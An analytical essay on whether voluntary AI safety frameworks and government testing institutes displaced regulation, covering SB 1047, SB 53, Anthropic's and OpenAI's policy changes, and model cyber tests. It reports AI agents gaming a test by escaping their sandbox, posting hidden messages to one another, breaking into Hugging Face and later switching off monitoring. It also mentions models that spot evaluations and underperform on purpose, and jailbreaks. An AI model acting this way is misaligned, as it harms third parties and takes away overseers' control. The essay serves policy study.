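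On paper, this was a halt rule for a large part of the industry. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed it. However, the pledge was voluntary and each company chose its own thresholds, so a company could raise a limit it found inconvenient and still claim to be complying.

### Preparation for law, or a substitute

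The idea came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) introduced the general scheme a week after Anthropic published its policy. METR thought wide adoption of good policies would greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe compared with business as usual, but it described them as a first step and expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

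Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the scheme, took the same position that October in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He did not think voluntary policies could substitute for regulation. In his view, even an early policy like Anthropic's reduced risk by making protective measures urgent and by making a pause more likely if those measures were not ready in time.

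Anthropic expected other companies to copy its policy and lawmakers to draw on the results. It also thought that once a model crossed a threshold, such as being able to help someone make a bioweapon from start to finish, the company could show governments the test results and use them to argue for rules that applied to everyone. Anthropic knew that the strictest safeguards, such as protecting a model from the spies of a major state, would probably be more than any single company could manage. It hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time those safeguards were needed.

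Critics within AI safety objected that a company could keep building larger models as long as its own staff and trustees judged the risk acceptable. The policy rested on the assumption that the company should be building these models and that good management could make this safe. Its definition of catastrophe covered only damage that a model caused directly, and Anthropic's first version explicitly excluded broader social processes in which AI played an indirect part. The critics feared that if governments copied the companies' procedure into law, the law would have the same gaps.

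That last argument is harder to test than it looks because it predicts that a law will pass. The critics worried about a law that narrows the problem to what the companies measure, which is the fifth route to displacement.

### SB 1047

The best early test was California's SB 1047, a bill State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and would have allowed the state's attorney general to sue them.

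Companies with frameworks responded differently to the bill. In July 2024 Anthropic asked the legislature to weaken it. Anthropic wanted California to drop most enforcement that could occur before any harm, let each company write its own protocol, and hold the company liable if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe. Legislators made several of the changes. In August Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It pointed out that leading developers already had protocols like those the bill required, but that nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about them. OpenAI, which also had a framework, opposed the bill and argued that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government.

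The July letter is an example of a voluntary framework weakening a binding rule. Anthropic could propose that companies write their own protocols because it already had one to show. Its reason was reasonable, since nobody knew which safeguards would make sense two years later and a statute is hard to update. But the law would have removed less risk with these changes, though they may have improved its chance of passing.

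Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Neither objection depends on voluntary frameworks. He also wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that California could not wait for a catastrophe. He applied the worry about displacement to the bill itself, saying that it could give the public a false sense of security.

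A year later, in August 2025, OpenAI made a clearer attempt to substitute a voluntary arrangement for state law. It wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's voluntary code for AI models. Newsom still signed a new state law the following month.

So companies did use voluntary measures to argue for less binding ones, but it is much less clear that they succeeded because of this. SB 1047 also faced opposition from investors, technology firms and members of Congress, many of whom would have fought it even if no company had published a threshold.

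### What the laws took from the frameworks

In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already doing roughly this. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI have similar requirements. Anthropic counts all three as successes for its Responsible Scaling Policy. It has an obvious interest in doing so, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, also describes company frameworks as a foundation for these rules.

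This is fairly strong evidence that frameworks prepare the way for law, as hoped. A legislator can more easily require a document that several companies have already written, and a company will have trouble claiming the requirement is impossible when its competitors already meet it. The two state laws mainly add consequences for dishonesty and neglect. Under SB 53, a developer must follow its published framework, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's law also relies on incident reports and fines.

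California's SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. Each developer sets its own thresholds and may revise them, as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change. A company can be fined for breaking its own rule, but it can avoid the fine by rewriting the rule first.

Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning those serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. They can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice or by another means that satisfies the European Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and restrict a model or order it off the European market. Of the three regimes, only the EU's gives a public body this last power,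 which Anthropic had promised to exercise over its own models.

The EU's rules have also widened the list of dangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Manipulation of people is not among them, nor is it on the framework's list of areas for further research. Anthropic also left persuasion out of its 2025 policy, saying it did not yet understand the subject well enough. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), to explain how it meets the Californian and European requirements. This one does include "harmful manipulation", which the Code names as a systemic risk. On this point the critics' fear was wrong, because the law covered more than the companies had chosen to measure.

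OpenAI now has one document for regulators and another, the Preparedness Framework, that it describes as going beyond the law in places. Anthropic has divided its documents in the same way. Both companies put the promises that exceed legal requirements in their voluntary documents, which they are most free to change.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February, less than two months after SB 53 came into force. The policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the demanding safeguards are now in the second category.

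The change is clearest at a threshold that appears in both versions: the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI research, which Anthropic defined as two years of normal progress in one. In the 2025 version, Anthropic estimated that "effective compute", which combines computing power with better methods, had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Two years' growth would therefore be 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold, which it rounded to about 1,000. A model that caused that much growth in one year would have required, at minimum, security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing it. In version 3.0, Anthropic recommends a similar standard of security to the industry. Its own plan is to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of its AI development, test its models' behaviour and publish the results for outside review.

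The pledge to pause survives only under certain conditions, and the old one was not quite absolute either.

| Situation | Policy from May 2025 | Policy from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model | Pause or withdraw the model until the required safeguards are ready | Delay until there is a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
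| Every competitor at the frontier has strong safeguards | Pause or withdraw the model until the required safeguards are ready | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor is going ahead without adequate safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, but must admit the overall risk and press the US government to regulate | No promise to delay, but must publish its reasoning about the risk |

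The third row probably matters most, since people worry about a race in which somebody is careless. The 2026 policy changed this case less than the headlines suggested, because a footnote in the 2025 version already allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor's recklessness made Anthropic's own contribution to the danger small.

Anthropic had rejected that kind of reasoning in its original 2023 policy, writing that a model's safety level should not depend on what other companies' language models could do. It added in a footnote that even if other models posed a catastrophic risk, that did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The retreat began well before February 2026. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level in advance, calling it needlessly complex. That May, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required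 protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that this protection was unnecessary for the dangers in question because an attacker was more likely to trick a public model into helping than to steal one through an employee.

The change log of version 3.4 lists nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and the company that had to follow the policy wrote all of them. None of these edits looks outrageous on its own. The later ones drew on experience, and a policy written before anyone had built the relevant models was bound to need revision.

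One of the three reasons Anthropic gave for the rewrite was that tests had turned out to be less conclusive than it expected. Its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

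The next reason was that Anthropic had expected governments to become more willing to act as the danger grew, but found that American policy had moved towards competition and growth instead. The last was that, although it had managed ASL-3 alone at a reasonable cost, it now thought that higher levels might be impossible without collective action. It cited a study by the think tank RAND, which judged that the highest level of security for model weights was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community.

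All three rested on an argument about competition. If a careful company pauses and careless ones don't, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but changed the policy because it thought the situation was likely enough to prepare for.

The argument has some force, because a pause by one company removes only that company's share of the risk. But it would have been equally true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and a pledge that applies only when it is easy to keep provides little of what Christiano valued. The new policy may still create urgency, because Anthropic has to publish goals for its safeguards and grade itself on them, but it does much less to make a pause likely.

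The episode is mixed evidence about displacement. Anthropic openly says that its policy can't replace regulation, and version 3.0 recommends that third parties govern all frontier developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate. A reader of the policy would not conclude that the problem is solved. But Anthropic had expected its thresholds to produce evidence that would persuade governments to get involved, and the tests were too ambiguous to do so. Meanwhile, Anthropic's pause rule may have made a legal one seem less necessary. California had already passed a law without a pause rule by the time Anthropic withdrew its own.

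### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

OpenAI reached one of its own capability limits six months later. Its 2025 framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High could make existing kinds of severe harm more likely, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical could create a new kind of danger, and needs safeguards during development as well. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI's rule for that case was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

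On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it had, using almost the same definition as in 2025. When OpenAI set Astra to attack a hardened web browser, the model found unknown flaws and combined them to escape the browser's protections and run commands on the underlying computer. It also found a way to give an ordinary user's account full control of a hardened operating system.

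OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published that day, called it the company's most capable broadly deployed model and its first at the Critical level.

Whether OpenAI kept to its 2025 rule depends on how one reads "halt", because it slowed development but never stopped it completely. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, it paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted its largest training run only on 28 August, under new security requirements. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists the evidence about Astra among the reasons for the slowdown.

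OpenAI could reply that the rule required a halt only until it had specified the safeguards, and that it had done so by the time it decided Astra was Critical. That reply is consistent with the rule's text, but it also exposes the text's weakness. *Path to Astra* says the safeguards must stop malicious users from mounting serious attacks and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes by itself, but it gives no score that would have counted as failure. OpenAI declared in a single announcement that Astra had crossed the threshold and that its protections were good enough for release.

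The protections were substantial. OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Other filters and monitors have to catch the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems when they couldn't solve a task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI accepted that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

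OpenAI released Astra because it wanted the benefits of AI to be widely available, because defenders could use the model to find and repair flaws, and because it judged that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Under its own rules, that last judgment belonged to the company's leaders. A group of internal safety specialists advises them, but OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* makes clear that leadership makes the final decision.

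Faced with the same difficulty, Anthropic changed its promise before it had to choose over a particular model, while OpenAI left its wording unchanged and decided that it had met the requirements. OpenAI's approach probably did more for safety in the short run, because a Critical designation brought delays, stricter controls and limits on who could use the most dangerous functions. Without the framework, OpenAI might have released much the same model with weaker protections.

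Yet the 1 September announcement is also what we would expect if a technical measure were acting as a licence. The 2025 text had led outsiders to expect a halt at Critical. At that point, the company instead justified going ahead by pointing to safeguards that it had both built and judged itself.

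## Government testing institutes that cannot stop a release

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own limits and then judged whether they had complied with them. A government can check those judgments by testing the models itself, and Britain and the United States each have an office that does this. Both offices depend on the companies for access to the models, and neither can stop the release of a model it is worried about.

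### How the institutes work

The British government founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. Companies let it test models before release under voluntary agreements. Its staff measure dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and try to break the models' safeguards. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. The institute works with companies on these defences, so it may deserve some credit for the improvement, though the companies had their own reasons to make it.

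The American office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announces further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the model can do without them. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can take place in classified settings.

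The developer and the government see the results, and the public sees part of them. AISI publishes a good deal, but strict non-disclosure agreements bind its staff, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. Even Parliament has had trouble getting a meeting. In a letter of 7 September, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director that its request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

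If a model does badly in testing, the institutes can tell the developer, warn ministers or officials, and in some cases publish their findings. NIST says its agreements result in shared information, "voluntary product improvements" and a better understanding inside government. The European Commission, by contrast, can order a model off the market.

### The Mythos tests

The AI Security Institute's best-known evaluation is of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, and Mythos succeeded at them 73% of the time.

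These exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack links many steps across many machines. The institute therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A full attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

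The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. Nobody was defending it, much of the usual security software was missing, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, but said it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones.

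The institute's post ended by advising organisations to install security updates, control access and keep proper logs. On 15 April two ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), wrote to business leaders in *AI cyber threats*. They asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, obtain a basic security certificate and sign up for a free warning service. They also said that "frontier model capabilities" were doubling every four months, a claim that went beyond what the tests had measured. The institute's published estimate was for the length of tasks in a narrow set of cyber exercises.

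Neither the test nor the letter obliged Anthropic to do anything. The company had already chosen to limit Mythos to a small group of organisations because of the model's capabilities. It expanded that group from roughly 50 to 200 on 2 June, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. So the strongest restriction on the model came from its developer, and the government directed its response at the people who might be attacked.

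That arrangement looked weaker two weeks later. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026), a peer said AISI had found ways around the safeguards of two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including ways to extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said Anthropic had released Fable anyway, and asked for a legal power to delay such launches. The minister did not dispute the account. She replied that the institute had tested both models, the government had advised companies on how to protect themselves, and existing regulators were best placed to handle the risks in their own sectors.

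By then the US government had used export controls to stop the models. According to one peer, it gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off everyone who was not a US citizen, and the minister said both models were now unavailable worldwide. Another peer understood that the reason was a security flaw. If so, the British institute had the expertise and several days' or weeks' warning, but a foreign government with a law it could use still made the decision.

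### What a test can't show

When a model carries out an attack in a test, that proves it can do so under the test's conditions, but a failure proves much less because the model might have succeeded with more attempts or more computing time.

Suppose a model succeeds at some attack 5% of the time and each attempt is independent. A tester who makes ten attempts has about a 60% chance of seeing only failures (0.95^10). An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

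The Mythos tests show how quickly a reassuring result can go out of date. In April the model could not finish "Cooling Tower", a second simulated network that includes industrial control equipment. The institute cautioned against reading much into this, since the model had got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never properly reached the industrial part. Anthropic then supplied a newer version of the same model, and by May it had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

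Test results also depend on how much text the testers let a model process. They allowed up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, for each attempt on a simulated network, and performance was still improving at that limit. They capped the shorter exercises at 2.5 million tokens, partly because without the cap the newest models succeeded so often that the test could no longer measure their ability. The institute says that results under this cap understate what models can do.

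A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) states that recent models detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to a model's weights and training records does not solve the problem. Such a model could deliberately do worse on a test of ability, or behave better in a test of conduct than it would in use.

Both possibilities cast doubt on tests that find nothing, but little on the Mythos result, since a model can't pretend to have taken over a network. Testing is much better at revealing danger than at ruling it out, so a rule that permits release whenever a test finds nothing relies on the least trustworthy kind of evidence that testing produces.

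### Britain's missing bill

AISI could have been a first step toward a British AI law. The Conservative government set it up in 2023, and Labour won the 2024 election after promising in its manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* reports that by September 2025 the government had not even published a consultation.

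Ministers' answers about when the law would arrive changed over time. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. A minister replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems "at the point of use", meaning where a hospital or a bank applies them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In January 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to speculate about future legislation. Six months later a minister offered the Lords a "regulation for growth Bill" instead.

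In September the UK government refused to support a backbench MP's bill to ban superintelligent AI, although it was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Parliament's human rights committee called for a new AI bill that month (Mondaq, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*), but the promised law had still not appeared.

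There is some evidence that the institute helped to displace legislation. *Artificial Intelligence: Legislation* (Westminster Brief, 2026) records the July debate, in which a peer pointed out that the institute could not compel companies to do anything. When another peer later asked whether an AI bill would not give everyone more clarity, the minister answered that Britain was "extremely fortunate to have the AI Security Institute", and that the government would act if it found gaps in the law. Ministers had also mentioned the institute in June when peers asked for stronger powers. Such answers are what one would expect if having a respected testing body made the lack of a law easier to defend.

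But a minister who doesn't want a bill will talk about whatever the government does have, and would have mentioned something else if there were no institute. Labour also made its promise when the institute already existed, which weakens the displacement theory. The public hadn't decided that the problem was solved, either. City AM cites YouGov polling in which nearly four in five people wanted an AI regulator and 96% wanted audits of powerful systems.

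The government's hopes for growth better explain the delay. Ministers wanted Britain to attract AI companies and thought sector regulators could handle most of the risks. But the institute may also have made them more reluctant to legislate. Its access depends on what the minister in June called its "great relationships" with developers, and a government that needs a company's permission to see its next model has a reason not to threaten the company with a law. No published document shows that this delayed the bill, but the same reason would apply with any testing body that relies on voluntary access.

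The institute's work also gave supporters of a law some of their best evidence. The peer who demanded a power to delay launches based the argument on what AISI had reportedly found in Fable 5. On 12 October, Narayan promised to amend a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament to cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents, and said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

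On this evidence, AISI probably neither killed the bill nor brought it much closer. It did make waiting more comfortable for ministers.

### The American plan to vet models

Mythos led the US administration, which had opposed most AI regulation, to consider checking models before release. On 4 May 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House might create a working group of officials and industry executives to design a review. According to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), one option gave the review to intelligence and cybersecurity officials, but a bad result would not necessarily block a release.

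Hatheway objected that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight, and that companies should not help design the review of their own products. Hatheway compared AI models with medicines, which companies must test in clinical trials under rules set by the Food and Drug Administration.

The comparison is a good one, but it also counts against part of Hatheway's own remedy, a network of independent, well-funded laboratories that would test models and publish what they found. The network would deal with the conflict of interest, but the laboratories would have no more power to stop a release than CAISI does. Drug companies pay for and run many of their own trials, but the system still constrains them because the regulator can refuse to approve the drug.

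The US plan to review frontier models became weaker as it was redrafted. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions reports of an early draft that would have made the review mandatory. The government would have sought up to 90 days with each model under a later version, but the White House cancelled its signing in May, when President Trump said he was worried about America's lead over China. The order he signed on 2 June reduced the limit to 30 days, and participation is voluntary.

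Under the final order, a classified test of cyber ability determines which models qualify for review. Participating companies work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who get a model early. The order says it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Binding rules would have to come from Congress, as Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) notes.

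Officials finished the detailed framework by early August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published it. Outsiders therefore couldn't check what the government had committed to do if a test produced a worrying result.

The order was reportedly weakened for fear of slowing American companies down, and that fear would have existed without CAISI. Voluntary testing therefore may not have displaced the mandatory review, although the agreements with CAISI gave the White House a ready alternative. OpenAI had offered California a similar alternative in 2025. On the day of the signing, however, OpenAI called for mandatory testing by CAISI before release, which was more than the order required. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* points out that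 such a rule would also suit large companies, because smaller competitors and Chinese developers would find it harder to meet.

A mandatory system was probably never close to adoption, so the voluntary one looks like a small gain over nothing. Critics usually complain that its reviews are toothless, but it also leaves companies facing real government power without published criteria for its use. The same administration that declined to create a licensing system pulled Anthropic's models that month at very short notice. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made the related complaint that officials could use the trusted-partner provision against companies that had fallen out with the administration. A statute could have set out when the government may stop a release and how a company can appeal.

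### The case for the institutes

Defenders of the institutes can admit that the institutes lack power but argue that a regulator could not do its job without them. Most people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them, and Hatheway notes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Mint reports that AISI has more than 100 technical staff, many of whom took a pay cut to join from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its budget is about £66 million a year, compared with $10 million for its American counterpart. A new regulator would need years to assemble such a team.

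This also makes it unlikely that the British institute drew talent away from regulation, the fourth route to displacement. Its recruits came largely from industry and academia, and Britain had no frontier AI regulator from which it could have recruited.

A regulator would also need the institute's measurements. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that trend continued during the two years a law might take to pass, the tasks would become about 34 times as long. The institute warns that its trend is not a prediction. Even so, a fixed limit written into the first draft would very likely be obsolete by the time the law took effect. A law that authorized a public body to update its tests would last longer, and that body would have to be very similar to AISI.

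The institutes have also survived changes of government. AISI has worked under Conservative and Labour prime ministers. CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed under Trump. Hatheway cites industry sources who say it was "sidelined", but it was signing new agreements by May 2026. If AISI closed, companies, universities and other governments could still use Inspect, its open-source software for running evaluations.

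But software is little help without a model to test. AISI found in September that it could lose access suddenly, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with it until American officials had reviewed them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. By 12 October the institute was testing new models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan told reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

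A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not force the US government to allow the model's export. In a dispute, British customers would probably go without the model. That would be a real loss, but Britain would no longer have models on sale that its own testers had never seen.

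## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and the voluntary response

The British and American institutes mostly test models that companies are about to release, but the most notorious AI accident of 2026 came mainly from a model that OpenAI never planned to release. In July, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, the models escaped from the test environment and broke into another company's computers.

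The models were working as agents, programs that pursue a task through many steps without a person directing each one. Other agents also got into real systems that year. Most of the early responses were voluntary, and it is still unclear whether they prepared the way for regulation or made it easier to delay.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the test that led to the attack, a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. To measure the models' full ability, staff left off some of the safeguards used in OpenAI's public products. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access.

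Agents in training had been getting round both limits since May. They left messages for one another on an internal server, and some found a way online. An internal team noticed in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the next problem did not understand what the messages meant. On 4 July the agents overloaded the server, and it failed. Security staff fixed the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the messages. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity tests, and by 8 July the agents were online again with a new message board.

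In the following days the agents broke into Hugging Face, hoping to find answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most agents already had the hidden answer but had concluded that the scoring program would also check how they found it. The program didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing. In its reasoning, one agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to the goal.

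Hugging Face's security team and AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion, and the company announced it on 16 July. By then OpenAI's agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI noticed only on 19 July, connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day, and told the public on 21 July. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that they were already cancelled.

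The sandbox seems to have acted as a licence, the third of the routes to displacement. In its first statement about the incident, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated" and said it had intentionally left its deployment safeguards off. Testing skilled hacking agents without those safeguards would have been hard to justify without trusting the isolation. This is an inference, since no published approval gives the sandbox as its reason. If it is right, the fair comparison is with a test with more safeguards or no test at all, and Hugging Face would have been better off with either.

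### What the developers had to disclose

Probably no AI law obliged OpenAI to tell the public what had happened. California's SB 53 comes closest, because it makes developers report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Most of the law's definition of these incidents requires a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk coming true, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The definition also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls, and lawyers could argue about whether these agents qualified. Even if they did, the law would have required OpenAI to inform the state, not the victim or the public.

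Other companies reported similar accidents. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of admissions after the Hugging Face attack, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. Because these were admissions, the public learned of the break-ins when developers chose to disclose them.

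A developer that discloses voluntarily also chooses what to count. In late July OpenAI said its agents had used four accounts on four other online services during the Hugging Face attack, and a few more in other tests. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later alleged that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that some of them got into foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. The two figures measure different things, and OpenAI was still investigating when it gave the first. But nobody outside the company could have worked out the larger figure from what it published in July.

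OpenAI asked two outside non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what the agents had done. They published 91 pages on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report. However, OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reported. The outside review therefore covered the attack itself but not the first messages in May, the team that noticed them, or the agents' later move into OpenAI's own network. It covered seven of the 69 days between the first message and the alert that exposed the agents.

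OpenAI itself disclosed the most embarrassing facts. Its technical report showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI deserves credit for that candour, but it was also the main source on its own mistakes.

### Repairs, pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI's first response was technical. It built more isolated sandboxes, restricted internet access and tightened control of model weights. It also put much more computing power into monitoring the reasoning its models write as they work, so that staff could step in sooner. It withdrew the model mainly responsible for the break-ins and encrypted it.

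These repairs are sensible, but repairs to this kind of system may not last. Weinberg called his own fixes metastable. In an extreme example, OpenAI rebuilt a server in July, and the agents were back online the day it finished. The new monitoring has also had trouble. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) recounts two of OpenAI's later disclosures, which Bonta used against the company. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside it had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

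OpenAI's executives also slowed the work. Besides the two-week pause in August, they stopped some training again in the autumn and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to the model released in September. These decisions put the company at a disadvantage while its competitors kept working, and they probably reduced risk more directly than any monitor did.

When Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause in February, it argued that a careful company gains little by stopping alone. OpenAI did stop alone for a while, but it did so after a public scandal and could start again whenever its leaders were satisfied. A short pause on those terms is much easier for a company to accept than an open-ended one that somebody else controls.

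### The embedded-evaluator pledge

Before the summer of 2026, outside evaluators worked largely on the companies' terms. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the report but could not tell readers what an unapproved version would have contained.

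Evaluators also usually began work only after the company had finished training a model. In September, Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models work against their developers, made a strong case that this had to change. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier. A model can be dangerous while a company is still using it privately. Much of the risk also depends on whether the company's monitors cover every use and how its staff react to a warning, and an evaluator who sees only the model can't check either. Apollo concluded that evaluators need the same access as employees. Apollo sells this kind of work, so it stood to gain, but the sequence of events in May and July supports its argument.

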